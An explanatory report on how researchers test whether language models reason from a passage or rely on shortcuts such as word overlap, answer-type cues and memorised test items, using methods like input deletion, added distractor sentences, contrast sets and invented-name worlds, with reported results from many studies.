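# Testing whether language systems reason or use shortcuts: out-of-domain question answering with negation, ambiguous words and new definitions

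## What these tests try to find out

A question-answering test gives a language system a passage of text and a question about it, and measures how often the system answers correctly. Researchers design some of these tests to find out whether the system worked the answer out from the passage or relied on a surface pattern in the wording that happened to point to the right answer. Saparov and Mitchell (2022) introduced one such test, FictionalGeoQA, in *Towards General Natural Language Understanding with Probabilistic Worldbuilding*. It has 600 questions about the geography of invented places.

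One test passage describes three rivers in a state called Wulstershire. River Giffeleney is 413 kilometers long, River Wulstershire is 830 and River Elsuir is 207. A rule follows, "Every river that is shorter than 400 kilometers is not major", and then the question, "What rivers in Wulstershire are not major?"

A reader who applies the rule compares each river's length with 400 kilometers. Only River Elsuir, at 207 kilometers, is shorter, so it is the answer. The other two rivers might also be major, since the rule covers only rivers under 400 kilometers, but nothing in the passage justifies listing them.

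A system can also answer without comparing lengths, by finding the sentence that shares the most words with the question and naming the river in it. The main words of the question are "rivers", "Wulstershire" and "major". The sentence that introduces River Wulstershire as a river in the state of Wulstershire has four matches, because it contains "river" and "Wulstershire" twice each. The sentences that introduce the other two rivers have three matches each, and the sentence stating the rule has two, or three if "not" is also counted. The system picks River Wulstershire, which is one of the worst possible answers because it is the longest of the three rivers.

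Word matching is crude, but it has often worked. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (2018) did a similar count on a range of existing reading tests. In most of them, a large share of the questions could be answered from the sentence that most resembled the question.

A different shortcut gets the river question right. A system can associate "not major" with "small", find the smallest number in the passage, 207, and name the river it belongs to, River Elsuir. It has ignored the rule altogether, but a grader who sees only the answer has to mark it correct.

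Both strategies are shortcuts, meaning ways to get right answers on a test without the inference its designers intended. Papers also call them heuristics. A question's context is the passage of facts and rules that comes with it.

Clever Hans, a horse shown in Germany in the early 1900s, is the classic case of reaching right answers the wrong way. The horse appeared to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that it was reacting to small, involuntary changes in the questioner's posture. It got 50 of 56 answers right when it could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when it could not. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) applies the phrase "Clever Hans effect" to models that reach high accuracy by using simple features of their data without learning a valid way to do the task,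 and reports that such models are common in medicine too.

### The systems that take the tests

Most systems that researchers test today are neural language models. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that can predict the next word from the words before it. Given "so long and thanks for", it assigns a high probability to "all" and a low one to "of". "Neural" means that the model is a network of many small computing units. Each unit multiplies its input numbers by adjustable weights and outputs a single number. During pretraining, the first stage of training, the network predicts each next word in billions of words of text, and a learning program adjusts the weights to make the correct word more likely. The model answers questions by predicting words in the same way, because in the training text a question is likely to be followed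 by its answer.

During training, the network absorbs a great deal about the world. Storing Virginia Woolf's name, for example, helps it complete "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is". This stored knowledge makes the models useful, but it also makes it harder to test whether they can reason from a text. A model that gets a question about a real river may already have the answer stored, so Saparov and Mitchell replaced the real place names with invented ones.

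Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to teach a model to follow instructions in general. Researchers have often used it to turn a model into a specialist by training it on thousands of labeled questions from a single dataset. The specialist usually scores better on new questions from that dataset, but the improvement is hard to interpret because the model may have learned the dataset's accidental patterns.

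Many recent models go through one more stage of training, on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where a program rewards correct responses. This helps to produce models with a reasoning mode, in which the model generates working before its answer. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for the company's Claude models, describes working in which the model restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and drops approaches that fail. Ideally, the working for the river question would compare three lengths with 400. Users cannot turn the mode off on several of the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, so an outside tester cannot run the same model with and without it. The tester also cannot read the raw working, because Anthropic provides at most a summary written by a different model.

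An older family of systems takes another route, and splits the job between two programs. The first is a semantic parser, which turns each sentence into a logical form, a statement of its meaning in a formal language. The river rule might come out as

∀x (river(x) ∧ length(x) < 400 → ¬major(x))

which reads: for every x, if x is a river and the length of x is under 400, then x is not major. The second program is a theorem prover. It takes a set of formulas as given and searches for a proof of another formula, using fixed rules of inference. From "River Elsuir is a river", "its length is 207", "207 is less than 400" and the formula above, it can prove that River Elsuir is not major. It cannot prove the same of River Wulstershire, however many words that river's name shares with the question.

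A theorem prover is more or less immune to shortcuts, but the parser that translates English into formulas for it is the weak point. English sentences rarely map neatly onto formulas, and the prover can use only what the parser produces. If the parser mistranslates a sentence, the prover may find no proof or may validly prove the wrong statement. A low score for the two programs together can therefore result from poor translation, even when the logic is sound.

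### What a score counts

The usual measure is accuracy, the share of questions in a test set that the system answers correctly. The important variant here is zero-shot accuracy, the share a system answers correctly without having seen any example from the test's dataset. Saparov and Mitchell report this figure for every system they compare, and they supply no separate training questions for FictionalGeoQA, to discourage fine-tuning on it.

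The term also has a second, looser use. Jurafsky and Martin call a prompt zero-shot when it contains instructions but no worked examples, so a model could have trained on thousands of questions from a dataset and still receive a zero-shot prompt. In 2022, testers could more safely assume that a model had seen no example, but they have to argue for it with a 2026 model, because developers pretrain on enormous crawls of the web and FictionalGeoQA has been free to download since its publication.

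### Why the route to the answer matters

A shortcut is a problem even when it gives the right answers, because it works only while its pattern holds, and users can't tell from the score when the pattern is about to stop holding.

*Machine Reading, Fast and Slow* (2022) gives the example of a question asking where the author of *Thoughts of Machiavelli* was born. A careful reader would first work out from the passage who the author is, and then look for that person's birthplace. A system can reach the correct answer, Germany, without doing either. It can use the word "where" to narrow the answer to the two places in the passage, Germany and the United States, and then pick Germany because it is nearer to the word "born". The paper concludes that systems relying on such tricks will not generalize to unseen examples. This is a little strong, since they will do fine on any new passage laid out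 the same way and fail only when the layout changes.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) showed how badly shortcuts can fail when a system has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A system could get this right by assuming that a sentence implies anything that can be built from its words, but it would then wrongly conclude that the same sentence implies "The actor was paid by the judge". In the standard training set for this task, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples that fit this assumption and only 261 that went against it, so training did little to push models beyond it.

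Four models trained on this dataset, including BERT, which was then one of the best available, all scored well on the ordinary test. On new sentence pairs where the shortcut fails, their accuracy was under 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for random guessing. When the second sentence only swapped who did what to whom, BERT got every pair wrong.

This result does not show that neural models will always rely on word overlap. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) revisited the problem and found the improvement its title describes. The 2019 models were tiny by current standards. The lesson about testing has held up better than the conclusion about the models. The ordinary and altered tests gave opposite impressions of the same four systems, and for years people had looked mainly at the ordinary test.

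Pairs of questions that differ only in the feature under test are a convenient way to build the altered test. For example, the threshold in the river question's rule can be raised from 400 kilometers to 420. A reader who applies the rule now has to list River Giffeleney as well as River Elsuir. The word-matching system still picks River Wulstershire. The system that picks the smallest number still gives River Elsuir alone, which was correct for the original question but is now wrong, so the change exposes its strategy.

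*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to recent models. It starts with a question that spread on social media in February 2026: the car wash is 50 meters away, so should I walk or drive? Most chatbots recommended walking, although the car has to be there. But a model that answers "drive" has not necessarily taken this into account, because it may favor driving whatever the errand. One way to check is to ask about going to the same car wash to buy a gift card, since walking is then the sensible answer and a model that always answers "drive" will get it wrong.

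The team wrote 100 such pairs, with edits as small as changing "couch" to "lamp", and had people confirm that each edit reversed the better choice. They scored each model by subtraction:

selectivity = (how often it picks the cautious option when the hidden constraint applies) − (how often it picks that option when the constraint is gone)

Selectivity is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for a model that always chooses the cautious option, even though that model gets every question of the first type right. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first of the ten models on the first type, with every answer correct, but it also chose the cautious option in 18% of trials where the constraint had been removed. This gave it a selectivity of 0.82 and moved it down to fourth. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest selectivity of the models, 0.88, about the same as the human raters' 0.87. The human figure is probably too high,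 because the test items were selected using the same ratings.

All ten models did better on the unpaired questions than on the pairs. The test used model snapshots from July 2026, so the result isn't limited to BERT-era models. The test differs somewhat from FictionalGeoQA, though. Li and colleagues leave the decisive fact unstated, and the model has to supply it from common sense, whereas the river passage states its rule. A model might be bad at noticing unstated facts and still be very good at applying a stated rule.

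This report covers three kinds of questions that test how a system uses the rules and facts it is given. In each, similar wording can hide a difference in meaning. Negation questions test whether a system acts on the word "not", which can reverse an answer while nearly every other word stays the same. Questions with ambiguous words test whether it picks the meaning the sentence requires. For example, "has" means different things in "a state has a city" and "a state has an area". Questions with new definitions test whether it can use a concept just introduced in the context, such as a rule that every river longer than 500 kilometers is major. The Wulstershire question combines a "not" with a new standard for rivers, and a system must handle both to reach River Elsuir by applying the rule.

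## What a shortcut is and how one is detected

Whether a strategy is a shortcut depends on what the test is for, so the definition of a shortcut refers to the inference that the test's designers intended. Naming the river with the smallest number is a shortcut on the Wulstershire question, which is about applying a rule, but it would be the right strategy on a test of finding the smallest number in a passage.

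Memorizing test items differs from using a shortcut because it helps only on questions that were in the training text. If that text contained the Wulstershire passage and its answer, a model can produce "River Elsuir" without using the passage. The smallest-number strategy, which is a shortcut, also works on new questions with the same layout. Testers can separate the two by writing new questions in the old style, on which shortcuts still work but memorized answers don't help.

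A lucky guess follows no pattern. A system that names one of the three rivers at random will be right a third of the time, and testers can calculate that rate and allow for it.

Legitimate rules of thumb are harder to separate from shortcuts. Someone answering the river question could reasonably ignore everything in the passage except the rule and the lengths, since the rule concerns only length. *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow* proposes that a system should rely mainly on information that a competent reader would also find relevant, and should keep doing so on unfamiliar material. The reader need not have known about the pattern beforehand. If a system predicted patients' health from drug interactions that doctors had not noticed, doctors would accept its method once they understood it, but they would not accept predictions based on the release dates of Marvel films. This criterion settles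 the extreme cases, but someone still has to decide what a competent reader would accept, and the studies below use quite different standards.

### Common shortcuts in question answering

The word-matching system in the river example used word overlap, which is probably the best-known shortcut. Wadhwa, Embar and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Inference-Oriented Reading Comprehension*, tested this shortcut on SQuAD, a large set of questions that crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. People who write questions with the passage in front of them tend to reuse its words, and the sentence most similar to the question contained the answer about 80% of the time. On NewsQA, whose question writers saw only a summary of each news article, the figure was between 38% and 52%, depending on the similarity measure.

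The order of events in a passage can also reveal the answer. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, describe this in DROP, a reading test that involves counting, sorting and arithmetic. Many of its questions about wars ask which of two events happened first. The passages usually tell events in order, so a system can often answer correctly by naming the event that appears first in the text and ignoring the dates. DROP's answers are also uneven in frequency, and the most common answer to "How many" questions is 2.

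Another shortcut uses the type of answer a question calls for. Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, built a simple program that looks at only the first word of the question. For "who" it returns the first person named in the passage, for "when" the first date, and for "where" the first place. They scored it with F1, a 0-to-100 measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words, so "Charles III" scores 80 when the expected answer is "King Charles III". On Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches, the program scored 35.9 and a neural model trained on the dataset scored 73.5.

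In multiple-choice tests, the options can contain cues to the answer. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an item whose options include Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A system can pick the soda can because it is the only drink, without using the question, which is about recycling.

Some cues are single words. In MNLI, the training set in McCoy and colleagues' experiment, the task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers often used "not" or "never" when writing contradictions, so these words predict the label "contradiction". If the first sentence is "The shop opens at nine", a system that answers "contradiction" whenever it finds "not" will be right about "The shop does not open at nine" but wrong about "The shop does not open at eight", which follows from the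 first sentence.

### Taking information away

The simplest check for shortcuts is to remove something that a reader would need. The tester scores the system on the intact test, deletes the question or the passage, scores the system again, and compares the result with the score for guessing. A high score after the deletion suggests a shortcut, because the system can't have worked out the answer from text it wasn't given. A milder version corrupts the text, for example by shuffling it.

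Sen and Saffari used both versions in six experiments. They fine-tuned BERT separately on five datasets: SQuAD 2.0, TriviaQA, Natural Questions, QuAC and NewsQA. All five include questions that the passage does not answer, which the model should leave unanswered. The table shows each model's F1 score on its own dataset, first intact and then after five changes. A high score in the last column is a bad sign, as explained below.

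| Dataset | Intact | No question | First word of question only | Passage sentences shuffled | Filler word added to question | Question negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 49.5 | 22.8 | 70.5 | 69.5 | 2.0 |
| TriviaQA | 58.7 | 30.4 | 31.8 | 38.7 | 56.5 | 42.0 |
| Natural Questions | 73.5 | 32.7 | 50.3 | 64.5 | 67.6 | 68.9 |
| QuAC | 33.3 | 20.2 | 22.4 | 32.4 | 31.2 | 16.1 |
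| NewsQA | 60.1 | 13.4 | 26.3 | 48.2 | 54.8 | 52.3 |

The SQuAD model scored 75.6 with the full question, 49.5 with no question and 22.8 with only the question's first word. Sen and Saffari attribute the gap between the last two scores mainly to unanswerable questions. A model that gives no answer when it gets no question is marked correct on all of these, which is hard to call a shortcut. The Natural Questions model is a clearer case of a shortcut, because its score rose almost 18 points, from 32.7 with no question to 50.3 with one word of the question, such as "who".

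Shuffling the sentences of the passage lowered the SQuAD model's score by only 5 points. Sen and Saffari infer that models can answer many questions without understanding how a paragraph is put together. But a human reader often could too. If one sentence gives the name of the Norse leader, a reader can find it wherever that sentence appears in the paragraph.

They also corrupted the training data by replacing correct answers with random strings from the same passage. When they did this to 90% of the answerable questions, the TriviaQA model fell from 46.8 to zero on answerable test questions, but the SQuAD model still scored 32.1, down from 78.5. Sen and Saffari conclude that some SQuAD questions must be trivially easy. They may be right, but the model could also have learned from the 10% of answers that were still correct, which amount to thousands of examples in a training set of 130,319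 questions.

The experiment with filler words added "really", "definitely" or "actually" to each question. This should change nothing, but every model lost between 2 and 6 points. Another experiment tested each model on the other four datasets. On every test, the model trained on that dataset scored highest, by 12 to 25 points. Word overlap explained part of the pattern. The more words a question shared with its passage, the more of the five models answered it correctly. On unanswerable questions, fewer models were correct when overlap was high, because it led them to give an answer.

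### Adding a misleading sentence

Deleting text can reveal that a shortcut is available, but it says little about what a system does when it has the whole text. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, kept the question and passage as they were and added one sentence to the end. Their method works as follows:

1. Take the question, such as "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", and change some of its key words. ABC becomes NBC, and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
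2. Choose a fake answer of the same type as the real one, here "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have crowd workers correct the grammar and throw out any sentence that would make the original answer wrong.

The resulting sentence shares many words with the question but does not answer it. In the main version of the test, a program tried up to five such sentences on each system and kept the one that lowered its performance the most.

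Jia and Liang ran this test on 16 published systems, and the average F1 score fell from 75.4 to 36.4. One system had correctly answered that John Elway was the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. After they added a sentence about a quarterback named Jeff Dean, who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", the system answered Jeff Dean.

People's scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, perhaps because the added sentences are rather odd. Much of this drop comes from choosing the worst of several attempts, since people make occasional slips on any question. When one added sentence was picked at random, people scored 89.2. Their errors also differed from the systems' errors. The four systems that Jia and Liang studied most closely took their answer from the added sentence in 96.6% of their errors, compared with 27.3% for people. This is good evidence that the systems were matching words,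 at least on these questions.

Training on such sentences raised one system's score on the altered passages from 34.8 to 70.4. Jia and Liang then moved the misleading sentence from the end of the passage to the beginning and used different fake answers. On this version, the retrained system scored 39.2, barely better than the original system's 34.3. It had apparently learned a new shortcut, which was to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

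### Small edits that change the answer

Adding a misleading sentence doesn't change the correct answer, but the small edit in a paired question does, as when the river question's threshold is raised to 420 kilometers. Gardner and colleagues call a group of such edited versions of one question a contrast set. They built contrast sets for ten datasets, mostly with one to five edited versions per original question. They recommend that a dataset's creators write the edits, since the creators know best what it should test. For many of the datasets, producing 1,000 examples took about a week of one person's work.

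Besides accuracy, they measured consistency, the share of groups in which a system gets the original and every edited version right. Consistency is the stricter measure. If an edit reverses the answer to a yes-or-no question, a system that ignores the edit gives the same answer twice and is right once, so its accuracy is 50% and its consistency is zero.

On DROP, a leading system of the time fell from an F1 score of 79.9 on the original test to 54.2 on the edited questions, and its consistency was 39.0%. On IMDb, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, the drop was much smaller, from 93.8% to 84.2%, and consistency was 77.8%.

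The edited questions might be harder than the originals. Gardner and colleagues checked this on four datasets by answering questions themselves, and their scores were 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited ones. DROP wasn't one of the four, and some of its edits added steps of reasoning. But the system scored 67.5 on questions with added steps and only 47.3 on questions where the edit rearranged the events, as one would expect if it relied on the order of the text.

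A contrast set can still miss a shortcut if nobody thinks of the right edit, and Gardner and colleagues say that a good result does not prove a system's method is sound. The last column of the table above contains a misleading good result. Sen and Saffari negated every question, turning "Who was the Norse leader" into "Who wasn't the Norse leader", and counted how often each model still gave the old answer. The Natural Questions model scored 68.9 against the old answers, almost as much as before, so it had largely ignored the negation. The SQuAD model scored 2.0, which misleadingly suggests that it understood the negation.

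But in SQuAD's training set, 85% of the questions with "n't" and 89% of those with "never" had no answer in the passage. A model can learn from this to give no answer whenever a question contains a negative word. That would produce the same low score, and Sen and Saffari think this is what happened.

### Shortcuts or stored test items

Input removal is harder to interpret with models that have trained on much of the web. If a model answers a question correctly after a tester deletes half the words, it may be using a cue in the remaining words, or it may recognize a question it has seen before. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations by testing eight language models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7, on MNLI and ANLI. ANLI covers the same task as MNLI but has fewer easy cues, because its writers tried to fool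 strong models.

The main experiment removed every noun from both sentences. To compare models with different starting scores, they calculated how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

R = 100 × (score after removal − chance score) ÷ (intact score − chance score)

The accuracy of RoBERTa, a smaller model fine-tuned on MNLI, fell from 87.8% to 72.8%. With three possible labels, chance is 33.3%, so RoBERTa retained 39.5 of its 54.5 points above chance, or 72%. The seven language models that answered without reasoning first retained 36% to 70% on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Model size made little difference.

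Grok 4.7, which always reasons before it answers, didn't fit the pattern: it retained 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI. This result comes from one model tested on 400 items per task, so it's too early to say that reasoning models in general behave this way.

The public training data of an earlier version of OLMo, one of the model families in the study, contained more of ANLI than of MNLI, the opposite of what we would expect if memorization explained the gap. A search for exact 13-word matches found text from 21% of the first sentences in MNLI items and 72% of the first passages in items from ANLI's first round. Items whose text appeared in the data also did not hold up noticeably better than the rest.

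The best evidence comes from 368 new items, based mostly on Wikipedia text from after September 1, 2026. Two models outside the study wrote most of the second sentences, 168 in the style of MNLI and 148 under instructions that ruled out the best-known cues. Human volunteers checked the labels. None of the eight models could have memorized these items. If memorization explained the results on MNLI, the advantage of MNLI-style items should have disappeared.

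Without nouns, all eight models, this time including Grok (50% and 42%), retained more on the MNLI-style items (50% to 75%) than on the cue-free ones (37% to 57%). Talman and Chatzikyriakidis then kept only nouns and verbs, which removes "not" and "never" along with other small words. All seven models tested on this version showed the reverse pattern, retaining 42% to 59% on MNLI-style items and 62% to 74% on cue-free ones. This reversal is hard to explain without the cues. However, the cue-free sentences were also longer, and only one volunteer checked most of the items.

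These results don't prove that the models use these cues when they have the full sentences. When the nouns are removed, answering "contradiction" whenever "never" appears may be the best that anyone could do. On the intact cue-free items, all eight models scored between 93% and 98%, so they can make the inference without the usual cues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis accept this, and conclude that such experiments are more informative about the benchmark than about the model.

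A high score on damaged input can also come from background knowledge. In the same kind of test on yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, the models received no evidence passages. They retained 64% to 89% of their advantage over guessing, most likely because they had already learned the biology in training.

### Guessing from the options

In multiple-choice tests, researchers often hide the question and show a model only the options. If it still picks the right one, they usually conclude that the item has a shortcut. Balepur and colleagues think this overstates the problem, because a model can succeed in two ways. Suppose the options are a soda can, Styrofoam, motor oil and medicine. The model can pick the soda can as the odd one out. It can also infer that the question is about recycling, because the other three are all hard to dispose of, and answer that question. Balepur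 and colleagues worry much less about the second way, since the model solves roughly the intended problem.

To separate the two, they gave three strong models from 2025 only the answer options and asked each to choose an answer and guess the question. Another model then compared the guess with the real question. An item counted as having a shortcut if the three models' majority answer was right but the guessed question was wrong.

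The distinction made a large difference on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. The models could answer 83% of the items from the options alone, but only 6% counted as having a shortcut. On HellaSwag, where a model had generated the wrong options, 31% counted as having one. The model that compared the questions agreed with a human annotator on 82% of the items in a validation set.

Their rule can go wrong in both directions. A model may "infer" the hidden question because it has memorized the item, and Balepur and colleagues found 47% of TruthfulQA online. The rule would treat such an item as harmless, although they check separately for items that appear on the web. The rule also counts some lucky guesses as shortcuts, since two of three models can pick the right option by chance without inferring the question.

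The shortcuts do not seem to have raised scores much. When ten models took the tests with the questions visible, they averaged 73% across the datasets on items with a shortcut and 77% on the others. Leaving out the items with a shortcut did not change the ranking of the models. A shortcut in the options may not help a model much if it can answer the question anyway.

### Judging the method itself

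All of these tests infer a system's method from its answers. Models that write out a solution give testers something else to examine. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for solutions that reach the correct answer but replace the step the problem is about with guessing, numerical search or something similar. They ask three questions of each solution:

- Does the shortcut replace an essential step, or only an incidental one?
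- Does it avoid the ability that the problem targets, or use that ability in an unexpected way?
- Does the reasoning establish the answer, or only show that the answer fits some of the conditions?

The same technique can therefore be legitimate in one problem and a shortcut in another. Trying possible roots of an equation is legitimate if trial is an accepted method and the solution covers every candidate, but checking a few cases and then claiming a general law is a shortcut.

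One example from Ren and colleagues shows how debatable this can be. The task is to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model estimated that the primes must be near 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers, and found six that worked. Ren and colleagues class this as a shortcut because it replaces the number theory they expected. But a whole number has only one prime factorization, so checking that the six primes multiply to the given number proves that they are the only correct answer. The solution fails only if the problem was meant to test more than finding the primes, and their description of the problem includes no further requirement.

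PhD-level experts labeled 300 solutions, with one expert per solution. Their labels were used to tune a panel of three language models that could judge thousands more. No model judged its own solutions. The panel agreed with the experts 75.4% of the time.

The panel found shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. These percentages include solutions with wrong answers. Among correct answers to the competition and exam problems combined, GPT-4.1, an older and weaker model, had the highest share with shortcuts, 44.1%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest, 8.2%.

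Part of the rise with difficulty comes from the choice of models, because only leading models were tested on the textbook problems, while weaker ones were also tested on the harder sets. If only the strongest version from each model family is counted, the figure still rises steeply, from 2.2% to 16.1% to 26.3%.

Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that the experts had found and wrongly flagged only 17% of the valid solutions. This reasoning works only where shortcuts are common. With those error rates, false alarms outnumber misses when fewer than about 30% of solutions are shortcuts, and ten of the eleven models had rates below 30% among their correct answers. The error rates probably also vary with the problems, since the panel flagged almost nothing in the textbook set. The figures for individual models are better read as rough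 estimates that could be too high or too low.

In a further experiment, which did not depend entirely on the panel, Ren and colleagues told three leading models not to use shortcuts and allowed them to say that they could not solve a problem rigorously. Under the strictest instructions, accuracy on hard problems fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined to answer 22.5% of the time. They mostly gave up rather than finding proper solutions, which suggests that they had not been taking shortcuts merely to save effort. The share of solutions that were both correct and valid in the panel's judgment also fell, from 34.7% to 31.3%, so the instructions seem to have prevented some valid solutions as well.

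## What "out of domain" means: new names, new topics, new combinations

An out-of-domain test uses topics, vocabulary or problem structures that differ from those a system trained on. Patterns the system picked up in training should fail on such a test, but a sound method should still work. Researchers use "out of domain" for at least four kinds of change, and a system can handle one but fail at another.

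Suppose a system has trained on thousands of questions like the one about the rivers of Wulstershire. A tester could change the topic by asking a similar question about income tax bands, or keep the rivers but give them names the system has never encountered. If the system has practiced comparing numbers in some questions and working out what "it" refers to in others, a question that requires both is a new combination of familiar steps. The tester could also make the proof longer by adding a rule that rivers that are not major have no ferries, another rule about rivers without ferries, and so on for twenty rules.

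### New topics

Finding a new topic for a specialist model is easy because its training questions form a fixed list. For example, news questions were new to the models that Sen and Saffari had fine-tuned on other datasets.

Models pretrained on much of the web have no such list, and few topics are new to them. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of MuSiQue, a 2021 dataset whose questions each require several facts from different documents. Its creators meant the questions to be unanswerable without those documents, but Llama-3.3-70B, a later model from Meta, gets an F1 score of more than 26 without them. It could do this without having memorized the questions if it knew enough of the facts, which were already on the web.

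Text written after a model's training ended, such as the recent Wikipedia text that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used, is new to that model. It will not be new to later models that developers train on it.

### New names

Fictional renaming replaces real names with invented ones, as in Saparov and Mitchell's Wulstershire. Gu and colleagues point out that a low score on invented material alone could mean either that the reasoning is too hard for the model or that the model lacks background knowledge it would normally use. To separate the two explanations, they built a pair of document collections that describe the same network of facts, one with real names and one with invented names.

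The facts, about 161,000 of them, come from Wikidata, a public database. A language model invented the new names under two main rules:

- A new name has to suit the type of thing. The Nile River can become the Lora River but not the Lora Pavilion.
- Related names have to stay related. If the city of Vancouver becomes Metronis, then George Vancouver, who gave the city its name, becomes Altheon Metronis.

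The new names also must not give hints about the originals. "Torioka" would be a bad replacement for Tokyo because it still sounds Japanese. Gu and colleagues shifted all dates by the same amount, which preserves their order, and left out measurements such as heights, because a model could recognize a renamed Everest from its height of 8,848 meters. They kept ordinary words like "dog" and "oxygen" so that models could still use general knowledge, such as the fact that hospitals have doctors.

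A language model then wrote more than 6,000 documents about the invented world. A model put the real names back in only afterwards, which kept the writing model from adding facts from memory. As a further check, Gu and colleagues told a model that each document described something real under a false name and asked it to guess the real subject. They removed every document whose subject it guessed correctly.

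The main test consists of 1,200 pairs of questions, which require two to four facts from different documents. One real-name question asks for the namesake of the city where Ryan Reynolds was born. Its twin asks the same about Derek Veylan, who was born in Metronis, so the answer is Altheon Metronis. The difference between the two scores is the knowledge advantage gap:

KA = P_R − P_S

P_R is a model's score with real names and P_S is its score with invented (synthetic) names. With no documents, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had an F1 score of 21.6 on the real-name questions and 0.2 on the invented-name questions, so KA = 21.6 − 0.2 = 21.4. The gap is expected, since nobody can know where Derek Veylan was born without reading about it. Gu and colleagues then gave the model the documents each question required, plus enough irrelevant ones to make ten. The scores rose to 88.1 with real names and 90.1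 with invented names, so KA = 88.1 − 90.1 = −2.0.

They also tested two intermediate conditions. In one, a search program retrieves documents once and the model answers from them. In the other, the model alternates between searching and reasoning. The table shows the gap for four models in all four conditions.

| Model | No documents | One search | Repeated search | Needed documents supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
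| GPT-5-mini | 21.4 | 25.4 | 16.2 | −2.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18.8 | 20.1 | 8.5 | −4.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 15.5 | 20.8 | 12.3 | −10.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 19.8 | 21.5 | 14.7 | −9.2 |

The last column matters most for tests like FictionalGeoQA, which supply the context with the question. In that column, all four models scored better with invented names, some only slightly. Gu and colleagues think that stored knowledge about the real names distracts the models from the documents. The scoring could also explain part of the difference. Real things often have several names, so a model that answers "USA" when the expected answer is "United States of America" gets no credit, while an invented country has only one name.

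GPT-5-mini scored 24.4 on the invented-name questions after a single search, but 90.1 when it had the right documents. The low score was therefore mainly due to missing documents rather than poor reasoning. The search program, which itself relies on a language model, did worse with invented names. Its top five results included 56% of the needed documents in the real-name collection and 45% in the invented-name one.

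The gap between the real-name and invented-name scores can mislead when both scores change. For GPT-5-mini, it grew from 21.4 to 25.4 when the model could search once, and Gu and colleagues take this kind of growth as a sign that search reinforces reliance on stored knowledge. Yet the invented-name score rose from 1% of the real-name score to 49%. For gpt-oss-20b, repeated search narrowed the gap from 20.8 to 12.3, but only because both scores fell and the real-name score fell further, from 41.0 to 30.7. The gpt-oss models had trouble following the format that the repeated search required.

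In a second task, models had to get from one page to another by clicking links, in at most 30 steps. All six models did better with real names. The gap was 15 to 31 percentage points when they were given only the links on each page, and 9 to 22 when they were also given the page's text. With real names, a model can use the fact that Ghent is in Belgium to predict that a page about Ghent will lead toward Brussels. A person would navigate the same way, so it would be odd to call this a shortcut in the bad sense. The result shows how much familiar names help models when they have to explore, even if they can reason well without them.

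Renaming removes stored knowledge but leaves surface patterns in place, so Gu and colleagues go too far when they write that success on invented material demonstrates reasoning in isolation. To find the namesake of Metronis, a system can look for a person whose name contains "Metronis". The word-matching and smallest-number strategies for the river question don't depend on real names either. To rule out both stored knowledge and surface patterns, a tester has to combine renaming with another method, such as paired items or distractors, which are extra sentences that may mislead a system that uses a shortcut.

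Renaming does have a practical advantage over new topics because testers can repeat it. Building both collections and the questions cost $372 in model fees, so when one invented world ends up in training data, a tester can generate another.

### New combinations of familiar steps

The clearest early tests of new combinations used short artificial stories. In bAbI, a set of such tasks from the mid-2010s, people walk between rooms and pick things up, and the system must answer where the people or objects are. By 2022 the best models were solving the tasks almost perfectly. Tamari, Richardson and colleagues (2022), in *Dyna-bAbI*, suspected that this meant little, because each task practiced only a few skills. For example, one task required a system to track an object that someone was carrying, and another required it to work out who "he" was in "John moved to the park. Then he went to the kitchen,"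 but none of the original tasks required both.

They wrote a program that generates stories with any mixture of these elements, and tested models on mixtures that were missing from the training data, although every individual element had appeared there. Models pretrained on ordinary text had over 99% accuracy on the original tasks but lost 20% to 50% on the new mixtures. Models built specially for bAbI, without pretraining, also started above 99% and lost 50% to 80%.

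Training on more varied stories helped far more than adding questions about the old ones, though accuracy on complex mixtures stayed below 70%. The models were small ones such as RoBERTa and T5, so the figures are of historical interest only. The method has also become harder to apply, because an outsider testing a 2026 model can seldom be sure that a combination is new to it, whereas Tamari and colleagues knew exactly which combinations their models had been trained on.

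### Proofs with invented words

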